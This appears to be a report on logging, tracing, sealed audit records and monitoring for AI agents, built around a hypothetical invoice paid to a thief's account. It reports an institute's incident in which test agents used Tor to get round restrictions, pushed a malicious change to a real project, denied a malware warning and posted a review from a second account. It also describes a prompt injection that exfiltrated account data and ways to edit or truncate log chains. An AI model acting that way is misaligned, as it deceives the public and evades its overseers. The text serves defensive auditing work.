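# Logging, Forensic Investigation and Governance for Accountable AI Agents

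## What an agent's run leaves behind and what an auditor needs from it

Logging for AI agents means recording what an AI system does during a task, so that people who were not watching can later establish what happened, on whose authority and why. Ordinary programs also keep logs, mostly to help engineers find faults. Logs matter more for agents because agents send messages, delete files, make payments and hand work to one another. If one of these actions does harm, investigators have to start from what the run left behind, which may be very little.

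### Agents and harnesses

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. An agent is a system that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools, such as a web browser, a program that runs code, or a payment service. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* by Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), a guide from government institutes and research groups that test AI systems, adds that an agent runs in a loop and works out for itself how to do the task.

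The harness is the software around the model. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) lists its jobs, which include controlling what input the model receives, which tools it may call, where intermediate results go and when the run stops. A tool call is a request that the model writes, such as to open a file or pay a sum into an account. The harness carries out the request and returns the result to the model as text, which the model uses to write its next request. The model never accesses the file or the account directly. The harness usually also writes the record of the run, and *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) starts from this double role.

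The record of an agent's run may be poor or missing. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) treats an auditable record as an optional part of a harness. Where a record exists, it is often a plain log file that a malicious tool can overwrite, according to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026). Even without tampering, the record can have gaps. Dai and colleagues describe SWE-agent, a widely used harness for programming tasks, which accepts one tool call per turn. If the model's reply contains three, SWE-agent rejects it and tells the model to make just one call, but logs neither the reply nor the rejection. Everything in the log is true, but a reader has no way to tell that something is missing.

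### An invoice paid to the wrong account

Suppose a company uses an agent to pay its suppliers. One Monday an employee tells this payables agent to pay the invoices due that week. One invoice, for €48,200, is from a supplier that has just written to say it has changed banks. The payables agent asks a second agent, the checking agent, to check the new bank details. The checking agent finds the supplier's letter in a shared mailbox. The letter is a PDF that somebody has altered. Its letterhead is genuine, but the account number belongs to a thief. The checking agent reports the number as confirmed, and the payables agent pays the invoice. Eleven days later the supplier asks where its money is.

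A log of prompts and answers would contain only two entries for this run, the employee's instruction and the agent's reply that it has paid all fourteen invoices. Both are accurate, but neither includes the second agent, the letter or the account number.

People who test agents know a simpler form of the problem. In an example from Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a flight-booking agent ends its run by saying it has booked the flight, but what matters is whether the reservation exists in the database. A tester can catch that error by checking the database. The invoice error is harder to catch because the payment does exist and the bank will confirm it. The mistake happened in the middle of the run, between the instruction and the answer. *Transparency in Agentic AI* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that with agents, risk and responsibility depend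 on the whole course of execution, not on any single output.

The handover between agents makes the problem worse. *TRiSM for Agentic AI* (Raza, Sapkota et al., 2025) reviews work on malicious instructions that spread from one agent to the next, and lists fraudulent transactions among the possible effects. The altered letter needs no hidden instruction, because a false number passes just as easily from the checking agent to the payables agent, where it looks like the checking agent's own finding.

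### Logs, traces and audit records

The vocabulary comes partly from software engineering and partly from accounting, and people use it loosely. Dubois and colleagues use "log" broadly to mean any record produced by using an AI system. A log can include the instructions and messages sent to the model, the text and tool calls it produced, the results the tools returned, and details such as times and error codes.

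A trace is more orderly. It records one piece of work as a tree of timed operations, called spans. In the invoice run, the whole task would be the root span, the handover to the checking agent would be one of its children, and the opening of the PDF would be a child of the handover. OpenTelemetry, an open standard that many tracing tools share, uses the same tree. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 90 studies, points out that only part of such a record has a regular structure. The tracing software sets each span's type, its parent and the name of the model. The questions, documents and messages are free text, which a program cannot easily check against a rule.

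Observability is the ability to tell what a running system is doing from the data it emits, whereas an audit record is meant to serve as evidence for someone who was not there. An engineer investigating a slow payment run wants durations and error codes and has little use for the name of the person who approved a change of bank. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) warns that a dashboard of prompts and tool names can be useful to its operators and still omit approvals, the caller's identity and the kind of data involved, and lack any protection against later changes.

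### What an auditor has to decide

Nian and colleagues distinguish accountability, auditability and auditing. Accountability is the goal, which is met when an auditor can determine whether the system complied with policy and can assign responsibility if it did not. A system has auditability if it produces, preserves and exposes enough trustworthy evidence to make this possible. Auditing is the work of reconstructing events, checking them against policy and assigning responsibility. In the invoice case, auditing starts when the supplier complains, but the system must have been auditable before then.

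Their central claim is that no agent system can be accountable without auditability. Without a record, the company cannot find out whether its own rule, its staff, the agent's developer or the mailbox provider let the thief in. The claim does not cover accountability in the ordinary sense of answering for the loss, because the company very probably still owes the supplier €48,200 whatever its logs contain.

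The paper writes the result of a sound audit as a verdict with five parts,

V = (s, c, ν, r, σ).

Here s is the action under examination, c the context in which it happened, ν the finding that it complied with or violated a stated policy, r the responsible component or chain of components, and σ the guarantee that nobody has changed the evidence. Each part corresponds to a question:

- What happened? A record that the payables agent called the payment tool is not enough if the amount and the account number are missing. The paper's own example is a log that shows a database query took place but omits both the query and the data it returned.
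- In what context? Nian and colleagues imagine an agent that sends an email after a policy check has blocked its first attempt, it has reworded the text and a person has approved the second version. If the log holds only the email that went out, an auditor can't tell a clean run from an agent that got round the check.
- Did it comply?
- Who was responsible? The chain can run from the user through the agent and an add-on skill to a tool and an outside service. Logs tend to catch the last link, the one that executed the action.
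- Can the evidence be trusted?

The third question can't always be answered from the record. Suppose the company's rule is that a person must phone the supplier after any change of bank details and before the first payment. To check this rule, an auditor needs certain fields, including one for the phone call. Nian and colleagues show that if a required field is absent from every step that could bear on a rule, the rule is undecidable from that record, however many other events the record holds. This is, as they say, "not a deep result", but it means that somebody has to choose the fields with the rules in mind before the run. Even then, an empty approval field may mean either that nobody phoned or that nobody recorded the call, and the paper leaves that ambiguity as an open problem.

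The paper acknowledges the framework's limits. The framework covers rules that a machine can check, such as "payment requires prior approval", but not questions like whether the checking agent took reasonable care. The paper argues informally, without proof, that five parts are enough, and its experiments test pieces of the scheme separately, all on the research group's own tools. Even with these limits, the framework works well as a list of what to require of a record.

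### The levels of a record

No single part of the system has enough information to answer all five questions. The tool calls pass through the harness, the rule about phone calls is in the company's own files, and the operating system can track which program opened the PDF. It therefore makes sense to record a run at several levels, which people call layered or hierarchical logging. For the invoice run, six levels would look like this.

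| Level | What an auditor can find out there | What it would hold for the invoice run |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation | Who owned the agent, and which rules and approvals applied? | The head of finance as owner; the phone-call rule; an empty approval field |
| Task | What was the agent asked to do, and how did the work end? | The employee's instruction; start and end times; fourteen payments |
| Delegation | Who handed which work to whom, with what authority? | The request to the checking agent; its permission to read the mailbox but not to pay; its reply |
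| Reasoning | What did the model write on its way to the action? | A remark by the checking agent that the letterhead matches, so the number is good |
| Tool call | What exactly did the agent do, and what came back? | The opening of the PDF, with a digital fingerprint of the file; the payment, with amount, account number and bank reference |
| Operating system and network | What did the machine do, whatever the agent reported? | The process that read the PDF; the connection to the bank |

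An investigator would probably begin with the tool-call row. If the record includes a fingerprint of the PDF, the supplier can compare it with the letter it sent and discover the alteration within minutes. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) calls for much more in each entry: the purpose of the call, the authorization behind it, its inputs and outputs, the state of the delegation chain at that moment, the policy decision, and links to whatever the call depended on. Those links take the most resources to store and search, but in this case they would also tie the payment to the letter.

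The reasoning row records the text a model produces while working towards an action. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) argues for keeping this text because intent often appears there before the model's actions reflect it. Whether the text faithfully explains why the model acted is a separate, disputed question.

An auditor can check all the rows above against the operating system's records in the bottom row, but these records don't capture what the events mean. *AgentSight* (2025) describes a gap between an agent's intent, which people and models express in ordinary language, and the low-level events that result. For example, an entry for a process reading a file looks the same whether the file is genuine or forged, and whether or not anyone wanted it read.

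None of the six levels would show who altered the letter, because that happened before the run began. Any record of who did it would be in the logs of a mail server that neither agent controls.

"Hierarchical logging" has no agreed definition, and other people would draw the table differently. Wang and colleagues sort records by where the software captures them: the execution as a whole, the invocation of a single model or tool, and the communication between agents or components. *AgentTrace* (AlSayyad, Huang and Pal, 2026) sorts them by content, into an operational part (the agent program's own function calls), a cognitive part (prompts, answers and reasoning) and a contextual part (dealings with databases, files and outside services). It also cites an earlier scheme, AgentOps, which has separate spans for reasoning, planning, workflow, task, tool and model. The same event can be recorded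 differently under each scheme. The payment to the thief is one invocation for Wang and colleagues, while AgentTrace would log it twice, as a function call and as a request to an outside service. Neither of the two three-part schemes has a level for the agent's owner or the company's rules, which is where an auditor's questions about compliance start. A buyer learns little from a vendor's claim to offer hierarchical logging unless the vendor lists the levels.

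### Moving between the levels

Six separate files would be of limited use without shared identifiers to link them into one record. In AgentTrace, every entry has a precise timestamp, a trace identifier shared by all entries for the same task, and a span identifier of its own. Someone investigating the invoice could search for the reference on the bank statement and find the tool call that contains it. They could then use the trace identifier to find the other entries for that task, including the handover to the checking agent and the opening of the PDF.

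This works only if the identifier is passed on in the handover. If the payables agent sends its request without one, the checking agent's work starts a new trace, and the investigator has two records with nothing to link them. Wang and colleagues find that this is a common weakness. According to them, current tools record activity inside one agent well but record interactions between agents less consistently, and logging both ends of an interaction is not enough unless the relation between them is also preserved.

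Linking the agent's log to the operating system's log is harder still. Investigators can match events by time or by which process started which, but both methods fail when an action happens later and in another program. For example, if the payables agent writes its payments to a file and a separate program sends them to the bank at midnight, the agent's log ends when the file is written. The system's log shows a routine program connecting to a bank, as it does every night. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for delays of this kind. The tool gives each exchange with the model a chain identifier and attaches it to the processes and files the agent touches, so a program that opens the file hours later picks it up. In two staged attacks, the tool traced a delayed action back to the exchange that caused it. Bao and colleagues have not measured how often it links unrelated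 events or misses related ones, so for now the results show that the logs can be linked but not how reliable the links are.

Existing logs cover some items in the table better than others. Wang and colleagues report that agent logs commonly include inputs, outputs, times and costs, but less often include reasoning and permissions, because software can observe the first four directly while somebody has toSeliberately expose the other two. Investigators can only guess at what was never logged. In the invoice case, the company would most likely know the amount, the account and the minute of the payment, but might well not know whether anyone had authorised the checking agent to decide on a change of bank.

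People who want to close these gaps emphasize different things. Some rely on layered telemetry, the data an agent emits at each level as it runs, which engineers watch live so they can step in before a payment goes out. Others want sealed audit records, which carry a cryptographic check that lets an outsider detect later changes. A third group focuses on delegated authority and wants every handover between agents to come with a record of who allowed what. Supporters of forensic readiness want the necessary evidence preserved and retrievable before an incident happens. Those who focus on governance say a named person or body must have a duty to keep the record and read it.

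## The case for layered telemetry watched in real time

Advocates of observability base their argument on timing. In the invoice case, nothing had gone wrong before the run began, and the money was gone by the time it ended. The checking agent passed on a false account number, and the payables agent sent €48,200 to that account, perhaps a few seconds later. Only a person or program watching during those seconds could have stopped the payment. If the company first opens its record eleven days later, it can learn what went wrong but probably can't get the money back.

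Testing before release helps less with AI agents than with ordinary software. Naik, Saroj and colleagues (2026) argue in *Traccia* that testers work under bounded conditions, while a deployed agent can reach situations that no tester listed. AlSayyad and colleagues add that an agent's own reasoning can lead it astray, even without malicious input and with all its tools working. If so, some failures arise only during a run and have to be caught then.

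Watching several levels helps because each one may look normal by itself. The payment to the thief and the checking agent's reply both looked ordinary. The run looks suspicious only to someone who can see that the account number differs from the one in the supplier file, that it came from an emailed PDF and that nobody has logged a phone call. Those facts come from three different levels, and a watcher needs to see them together within seconds.

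### How a trace follows the invoice

Engineers developed distributed tracing for web services in which one click sets off requests to many programs. The method also works for agents with little change. Each span holds the trace identifier, its own identifier and the identifier of its parent, which is the span that was running when it began. When an operation ends, the software adds the end time and the outcome and sends the span to a store, where a program uses the parent identifiers to rebuild the tree of spans.

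To keep the checking agent's spans in the same tree, the payables agent's request has to carry the trace identifier and that of the calling span. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) has standardised a header for this, called Trace Context, and the Traccia platform uses it. The spans of the invoice run would then form a tree like this one:

```
invoke_agent payables               09:02:10 to 09:06:41
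├─ chat model-a                     plans the work
├─ execute_tool list_due_invoices   returns 14 invoices
├─ invoke_agent checking            09:03:02 to 09:03:31
│  ├─ chat model-b                  asks for a mailbox search
│  ├─ execute_tool search_mailbox   finds the letter
│  ├─ execute_tool open_pdf         returns the altered text
│  └─ chat model-b                  confirms the number
├─ chat model-a                     accepts the number
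├─ execute_tool pay_invoice         €48,200 at 09:03:40
├─ execute_tool pay_invoice         (13 more spans like this)
└─ chat model-a                     writes the reply
```

The names on the left follow OpenTelemetry's conventions. *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* prescribes `invoke_agent` plus the agent's name for a call to an agent, and *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* prescribes the operation plus the model's name for a call to a model. The indentation shows that the PDF was opened on behalf of the checking agent, which was working for the payables agent. It doesn't show whether the payables agent had authority to let another agent decide.

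Each span also carries attributes, which are named values such as the model or the number of tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes). For a call to an agent, OpenTelemetry requires the operation and the model's provider. It also requires the agent's name, identifier and version, and an identifier for the conversation, when these are available. It only recommends token counts and the reason the model stopped.

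Traces include the system instructions and the chat history only if a company opts in. In the invoice case, the false number reached the payables agent as text in its chat history. A default trace would show that the checking agent ran for 29 seconds and finished without an error, but not what it told the payables agent.

### A vocabulary that is still changing

An alert rule searches for certain values in certain fields, so it depends on the field names staying the same. OpenTelemetry labels its naming conventions for generative AI "Development", its status for specifications that may still change. Greptime (2026), a database vendor that has tracked the versions, found no public date for stabilisation as of May. Version 1.37 replaced the field `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`. Version 1.39 added conventions for the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting agents to tools,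 and version 1.41 required a tool span's name to include the tool's name.

The conventions have also since moved to a separate repository, according to *Moved*, OpenTelemetry's short notice on the old page. Wang (2026) dates the move to June 2026 in a vendor's guide, *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, and adds that the new repository had no official release as of 21 August.

OpenTelemetry asks the makers of existing tracing tools to keep the old names by default and let users opt in to the new ones, which keeps old dashboards working. But a company with two agents may then receive two sets of names. A rule that searches for `gen_ai.provider.name` will miss an agent that still emits `gen_ai.system`, and no error message will show that the alert failed. Companies building on the conventions now should probably record which version each agent uses and retest their rules after every upgrade.

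### Capturing events inside the program and beneath it

AgentTrace, the framework from AlSayyad and colleagues, creates spans inside the agent's own program, which has to be written in Python. The developer adds one call to start the logger and another to hand it the agent, without changing the agent's logic. AgentTrace then replaces each of the agent's public methods (named pieces of the program, such as `pay_invoice`) with a wrapper that takes the same inputs. The wrapper writes a start event with a summary of those inputs, runs the original method, and writes a second event with the duration and a summary of the result. If the method fails, the wrapper logs the error and passes it on, so the program reacts as it would without the logger.

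These are the operational events in AgentTrace's three-part scheme. The cognitive events come from the model's output. If an answer contains a marked section of reasoning, AgentTrace removes and logs it, then returns the rest. Contextual events come from OpenTelemetry's ready-made patches for common Python libraries, which emit a span whenever the program makes a web request or queries a database. A query's span would contain the query and the number of rows returned.

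AlSayyad and colleagues describe the overhead as minimal, which is plausible because a successful call produces only two events and the program exports them in batches in the background. But they report no measurements of overhead and no test of whether the logs help anyone find a fault or an attack. The summaries are also a weakness for an auditor, because a summary of the inputs to `pay_invoice` could easily omit the account number.

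The wrappers also miss anything that doesn't pass through the wrapped methods and patched libraries. If the model writes a shell command that starts another program, the log will show that the command ran, but not what the other program did.

*AgentSight* presents a tool that closes this gap by monitoring the agent from the operating system's kernel, the core that every program must use to open a file, start another program or access the network. The tool uses eBPF, a Linux facility for running small, safety-checked programs inside the kernel. Some of its probes attach to the functions that encrypt and decrypt the agent's traffic and can copy prompts and answers as readable text. Others record new processes, opened files and network connections. To limit the volume of data, a filter keeps only events from the agent's process and its descendants.

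AgentSight then matches each action to a model answer using three clues: whether the acting process descends from the agent, whether the action came within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds after the answer, and whether a file name, address or command from the answer reappears in the action. A second language model checks the combined trace for anything that looks wrong.

One of the paper's tests shows what this adds to a harness log. A coding agent had to download and build a program. The program's README sent it to a web page with a hidden instruction, and the agent then sent the machine's list of user accounts to an outside server, using a command that looked like part of the build. A harness might log only that the command succeeded. AgentSight captured 521 events, merged them into 37 and linked the web page to the outgoing data. The second model gave the trace a high attack score because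 the actions didn't fit the agent's stated goal.

The paper does measure overhead, on three programming tasks with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code.

| Task | Without AgentSight | With AgentSight | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding a code repository | 127.98 s | 132.33 s | 3.4% |
| Writing code | 22.54 s | 23.64 s | 4.9% |
| Compiling the repository | 92.40 s | 92.72 s | 0.4% |

The average is 2.9%. Each figure comes from three runs with the tool and three without, a small sample when a model's response time varies between runs and the code-writing gap is about one second. The paper does not report the cost or delay of the second model. Its evidence on detection is three case studies: this attack, an agent stuck repeating a failed search, and six coding agents that blocked one another's files. It reports no rate of false alarms or missed attacks.

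I would expect AgentSight to do worse on the invoice.

The second model caught the coding agent because the agent's actions clashed with its task. The checking agent, however, did just what its task required when it searched for the letter, read it and reported the number. Delayed actions are also a problem. If a separate program sends the payments to the bank at midnight, the filter discards the program's events because the program doesn't descend from the agent.

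### Turning records into alerts

To catch trouble as it happens, a program has to compare incoming data with a description of trouble, then alert a person or stop the run. The simplest description is a rule, such as "no payment to a changed account without a logged phone call". A threshold is a rule with a number, such as a limit on spending per hour. A baseline is drawn from the system's own past. If a supplier has used one account for six years, a different account is unusual even though no rule forbids it.

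Traccia, a commercial product, has seven layers, starting with the running agent. The next layers capture OpenTelemetry spans, add costs, display the traces and look for safety checks. The top layers hold a register of agents, an incident log and a queue where compliance staff approve or reject flagged traces, and they export the results as evidence for auditors. As data arrives, the platform compares it with thresholds for spending, retries, duration, tokens and error rate, and raises an alert if a run exceeds one.

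None of these five thresholds would have stopped the invoice payment, because the run was cheap, short and free of errors. They are suited to catching runaway agents, such as the one in AgentSight's tests that kept repeating a failed search. To catch the theft, the company would have to write its own rule about bank details.

It would also have to apply the rule before the bank accepts the payment. Traccia's safety layer examines spans that have already ended, and a payment span ends after the bank has accepted the payment. Naik and colleagues acknowledge that the system mostly works in an "observe and alert" mode, and leave active blocking by policy to future work. In their worked example, an assistant for loan applications does reject a suspected malicious instruction before the model receives it, but through a check that the developer placed in the application. A similar check in front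 of `pay_invoice` could hold a payment until someone has phoned the supplier. AgentTrace records a start event before the payment, but its wrapper doesn't wait for anyone to read the event.

The paper on Traccia gives no figures for overhead, detection or false alarms. Most of its authors work for Traccia's maker, and the paper compares Traccia with eight rival platforms by listing features without testing them.

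False alarms decide whether a rule is usable. Let p be the share of payments that are fraudulent, d the chance that the rule flags a fraudulent payment and f the chance that it flags an honest one. The chance that a given alert is real is then

pd / (pd + (1 − p)f).

Suppose the company pays 36,000 invoices a year and one of them is fraudulent. A detector that catches 90% of frauds and wrongly flags 1% of honest payments would produce about 360 false alarms a year, and each alert would have about a 1 in 400 chance of being real. After a few months, staff would probably start dismissing alerts unread.

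A narrower rule, which holds the first payment after a supplier changes banks, works better. If 200 suppliers change banks each year, the rule produces 200 alerts. Almost all of them are still false, but a five-minute phone call settles each one, for a total of about 17 hours of work a year. The rule needs the account number from the payment call, the old number from the supplier file and someone assigned to phone, but no model of normal behaviour.

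METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, increased its monitoring after somebody stole one of its API keys, the credentials that give a program access to a paid service. It also worked to get rid of "noise" alerts and added spending alerts to keys where it could. Wider coverage tends to produce more noise, so it makes sense to reduce noise while expanding coverage.

A monitor can also raise no alert because it doesn't classify the activity it records as a threat. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, set AI agents to look for weaknesses in a copy of its own research platform, which had the same detection systems as the real one. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* reports that a basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity as a security event. A more advanced system, with sensors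 on the machines themselves, flagged some of it, including repeated attempts to assume credentials and unexpected traffic. This result supports monitoring at the machine level, but it comes from a single case, and AISI doesn't give the number of false alarms from either system.

The alert also has to reach someone who understands it and can act on it. An engineer on night duty may be able to stop the payables agent but won't know whether a supplier has really changed banks, while the head of finance can find out but may have no way to stop the agent.

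### The UK AI Security Institute's containment case

AISI had to respond to a real alert in the summer of 2026 while testing seven models in 122 runs on two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. It had deliberately given the agents access to the open internet and switched off the filters that developers normally use to block dangerous requests.

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says that on the morning of 28 July, the institute's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. The team running the test began reading the agent's activity within minutes and found that it had proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Within an hour of the alert, staff had declared an incident, stopped all the runs and isolated the machines.

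They then reviewed all 122 runs with automated scans and by hand, and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of them. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two. AISI has found no resulting real-world harm.

The response supports layered telemetry. Traffic data showed staff which machine to look at, and the agent's own record showed them what it was doing. The Tor traffic alone might have been harmless, and without the traffic data, staff with 122 runs to read might not have reached the right transcript for days. People connected the two layers and had the authority to shut everything down.

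But the alert came late, three days after the unsanctioned behaviour began on 25 July. The most serious run lasted 34.5 hours, according to a diagram from AISI's technical report that Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, reproduces. During that run, a member of the public warned on GitHub that the code contained malware, and the agent had time to deny it and post a favourable review from a second account. AISI attributes the detection to general monitoring "after the fact", and says monitoring built to watch the evaluation could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner.

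Detection also depended on the agent's choice to use Tor to get round restrictions on GitHub. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* describes five other runs that exposed attack tools through public tunnelling services, which connect a private machine to the internet. A rule for detecting Tor would not match that traffic.

AISI is now building monitoring that can flag or block out-of-scope actions during a test, along with finer controls on internet access. It could also look for similar behaviour that nobody noticed at the time, but only because it had kept older transcripts. iTnews reports that it has scanned about 40,000 of them, close to four million messages.

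### When telemetry is sampled, incomplete or lost

Critics object that engineers built telemetry for debugging, where losing some data does little harm. An engineer can find out why payments are slow from a sample of one trace in a hundred, but that sample has only a 1% chance of including the trace an auditor needs to investigate a particular payment.

The tools described above confirm this. Traccia sets a default sampling rate when it starts. By default, it also limits spans to ten levels of nesting to stop a runaway loop from filling the memory. A long chain of agents calling agents could therefore lose its deepest part. Traccia deletes raw traces on a schedule that depends on the customer's billing plan, but keeps reviews and incident records separately. Its optional filter for personal data removes matching text before export. If a company extended that filter to bank account numbers,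 it would erase the most important field in the invoice case.

In AgentTrace, a logging failure never stops the agent. If the system can't reach the remote store, it writes to a local file instead. This is sensible for a research assistant, but it means a payments agent can send money without logging the payment. Exporting in batches adds a smaller risk, because a crash can destroy the events not yet exported, which are the last ones before the crash.

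Supporters of telemetry can answer that most of these are settings a company can change. For example, it can record every payment in full and sample only routine model calls. But it has to choose the sampling criterion carefully. For spans that record an agent's creation, OpenTelemetry lists five attributes that can matter for sampling and should be present from the start: the operation, the provider, the model, and the server's address and port. A sampler that has only fields like these can't identify a payment to a new account. The company can instead decide whether to keep each trace once it is complete, but it then has to store everything temporarily.

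A company could also block the payment tool from running until the logging system confirms the entry. A fault in the logging system would then stop all payments, including legitimate ones. That risk seems reasonable for large payments to changed accounts, but few companies would accept it for every tool call.

Even with good settings, a missing span is hard to interpret. If the trace contains no phone call to the supplier, the call may never have been made, the sampler may have dropped the span, or the export may have failed. A live monitor can hold the payment and check whether the call was made. An auditor who arrives eleven days later can't recover the missing span from the trace, and would at least need a count of the spans the software created to compare with the number in the store.

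## The case for sealed audit records

Supporters of sealed records imagine an auditor who arrives eleven days late and has no reason to trust the company. By then the supplier wants its €48,200. The company may claim that the supplier's own letter gave the wrong number, while the developer of the payables agent may claim that an employee made the payment by hand. Each would benefit from a slightly different log. A log that one of them could have edited, or that could have lost entries without anyone noticing, won't settle the dispute, even if it was useful to the engineers.

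*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) separates audit from logging. Programs emit log entries wherever a developer thought to add them, and nobody guarantees that the entries are complete or unaltered. An audit record must have a fixed structure, be complete by construction (the system can't act without writing a record), reveal tampering and remain usable when the auditor has only some of the records. By this standard, labeling part of a log stream "compliance" doesn't make it an audit record.

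Nian and colleagues make the same demand measurable. Their five conditions for an auditable system are action recoverability, lifecycle coverage, policy checkability, responsibility attribution and evidence integrity, which match the five questions an auditor has to answer. Each condition has its own metrics. Those for recoverability include the share of relevant actions that appear in the record and the share of necessary fields that survive for each recorded action. A log that lists all fourteen payments without amounts or account numbers would score 100% on the first and close to zero on the second. A system counts as auditable if it reaches a chosen threshold on every condition, though the paper gives no guidance on setting the thresholds. The other four conditions depend on integrity, because an auditor can't rely on any field that somebody may have changed.

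### Recording at the permission check

The usual way to make a record complete is to put a policy check between the model and its tools. When the payables agent writes a call to `pay_invoice`, the check compares it with the company's rules and can allow it, refuse it or hold it for a person. The check records its decision before letting an allowed call through, and if the write fails, the call doesn't run. The record therefore has an entry for every payment and every refused attempt. A log kept by the payment tool would miss the refused attempts because those calls never reach the tool.

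In Tallam's design, a policy engine called the reasoning plane makes each decision. (It applies rules and has nothing to do with the model's own reasoning.) Four other planes, for network, identity, endpoint and data, carry the decision out with the company's existing security tools. Each decision produces one evidence record,

e(a) = ⟨Π, D(a), C, R, χ, μ⟩.

Here Π is the chain of people and agents on whose authority the action a would happen, D(a) is the decision, C is the set of policy clauses behind the decision, R is a report from each of the four planes on whether it did its part, χ is a set of identifiers that link to related records, and μ is the seal. For the payment to the thief, C might be the most useful part. If C contained no clause about changes of bank details, the auditor would know that the company had never put its phone-call rule into the system.

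The identifiers in χ also let an auditor who holds only the payment record see that a record of the checking agent's work should exist. Tallam tested this on 1,000 synthetic workflows by withholding some of the records. The reconstruction never left out an action that had happened. Under the paper's own definition, the reconstruction should narrow as more records become available, but it never did, so the test doesn't show that extra records help an auditor rule anything out. The agent and the four planes were also simulated, so the result is weak evidence of how the design would perform in a working company.

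Nian and colleagues tested Aegis, their program for intercepting and checking real tool calls. Over 1,000 calls, Aegis added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call and no more than 23.1 milliseconds to 99% of calls. The invoice run made 17 tool calls, so Aegis would have added about 0.14 seconds to a run of four and a half minutes. It blocked all 48 attacks in the group's test set and wrongly flagged six of 500 harmless calls (1.2%). At that rate, it would wrongly flag more than 400 of the company's 36,000 payments a year. Its records identify the program that made a call but not the full chain of delegation above it, so they would show that the payables agent paid, but perhaps not that it had relied on the checking agent.

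Reported delays for other designs are much smaller. All the checks in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) take about 174 microseconds for a request with one tool call, and *Governed MCP* (2026), which puts the checkpoint in the operating system's kernel, reports 0.73 microseconds for the audit record. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the 8.3 milliseconds include a network round trip and a scan of the call's contents, whereas the 0.73 microseconds cover only the hash-chained log entry. All of these delays are tiny compared with a model call, which takes seconds, so speed is a weak objection to recording at the checkpoint.

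A stronger objection is that the record is complete only for actions that pass through the checkpoint. Like AgentTrace's wrappers, the checkpoint misses whatever a program does after a shell command starts it. For this reason, *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) lists completeness as a non-goal and promises to protect only the events that reach its recorder.

Completeness can at least be tested. *Mandato* (2026) proposes counting the calls that the tools received and comparing them with the entries in the log, while testers restart the checkpoint and cut off the service that makes its decisions. The target is 100%, and any gap is treated as "a defect, not a statistic". This is still a plan without results, but it is the right kind of test because the count doesn't come from the log. The payables company could run a similar test every month by matching outgoing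 payments on the bank statement to entries in the record.

### A chain of four records

To make the record tamper-evident, designers nearly always start with a hash function. This is a public procedure, H, that turns any data into a short string of fixed length. Changing one character of the data gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same result. In a hash chain, the program computes each new hash from the previous hash and the new record joined together:

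hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ∥ rᵢ).

Four records from the invoice run would form this chain, where h₀ is a fixed starting value:

| Record | Content | Stored hash |
|---|---|---|
| r₁ | 09:03:02, payables agent asks checking agent to check the new bank details | h₁ = H(h₀ ∥ r₁) |
| r₂ | 09:03:15, checking agent opens the PDF in the shared mailbox | h₂ = H(h₁ ∥ r₂) |
| r₃ | 09:03:31, checking agent reports the number as confirmed | h₃ = H(h₂ ∥ r₃) |
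| r₄ | 09:03:40, payables agent pays €48,200 | h₄ = H(h₃ ∥ r₄) |

Suppose the company's insurance doesn't cover payments based on emailed bank details, so somebody changes record 2 to make it look as if the checking agent read the supplier file instead of the PDF. An auditor who computes H(h₁ ∥ r₂) from the altered record gets a value that differs from the stored h₂. If the editor also replaces h₂, the new value doesn't produce the stored h₃, and replacing h₃ causes the same mismatch at h₄.

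But the editor can recompute all three. The hash function is public, the work takes microseconds, and the resulting false chain is as consistent as the true one. A chain kept entirely by its owner therefore exposes only a careless editor. It offers real protection once somebody outside the company holds h₄, because this 32-byte value covers the whole history and no altered version of the four records will produce it.

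Cutting off the end of the chain takes even less work. To support the story that an employee paid by hand, the developer only has to delete record 4, since the bank statement shows that money left the account but may not show which program sent the order. After the developer deletes r₄ and h₄, the auditor finds three records and three correct hashes. Each hash depends only on the records up to that point, so nothing in the remaining chain refers to the missing payment. An outside copy of h₄ or a reliable note that the chain should have four records would expose the deletion.

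*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* reports this weakness in its own signed log, whose checks caught changes to an entry's identity, time or tool but missed deletions from the end. Tallam deleted one random record in each of 2,000 trials. A bare chain revealed 88.2% of the deletions, and regularly recording the latest hash outside the log raised this to 100%. The 88.2% mostly reflects how short the test logs were. If a chain misses only the deletion of the last record, it will miss one in four random deletions from the four-record invoice chain but only one in 10,000 from a log of 10,000 records. Someone with something to hide won't delete at random, though, and may well want to remove the end of the log.

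### Signatures and changing keys

Digital signatures make recomputing the chain harder. The recording program signs each hash with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Nian and colleagues score the integrity of unprotected records as 0, append-only records as 1, hash-chained records as 2 and signed records as 3. But the machine that writes the log needs access to the private key, so an intruder who takes over that machine can rewrite earlier entries and sign them again.

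Cryptographers solved this problem in the 1990s by changing the key after every entry. In a simple version, the machine computes a tag for each record with a secret key and then derives the next key from the current one:

tᵢ = MAC(kᵢ, rᵢ), kᵢ₊₁ = H(kᵢ).

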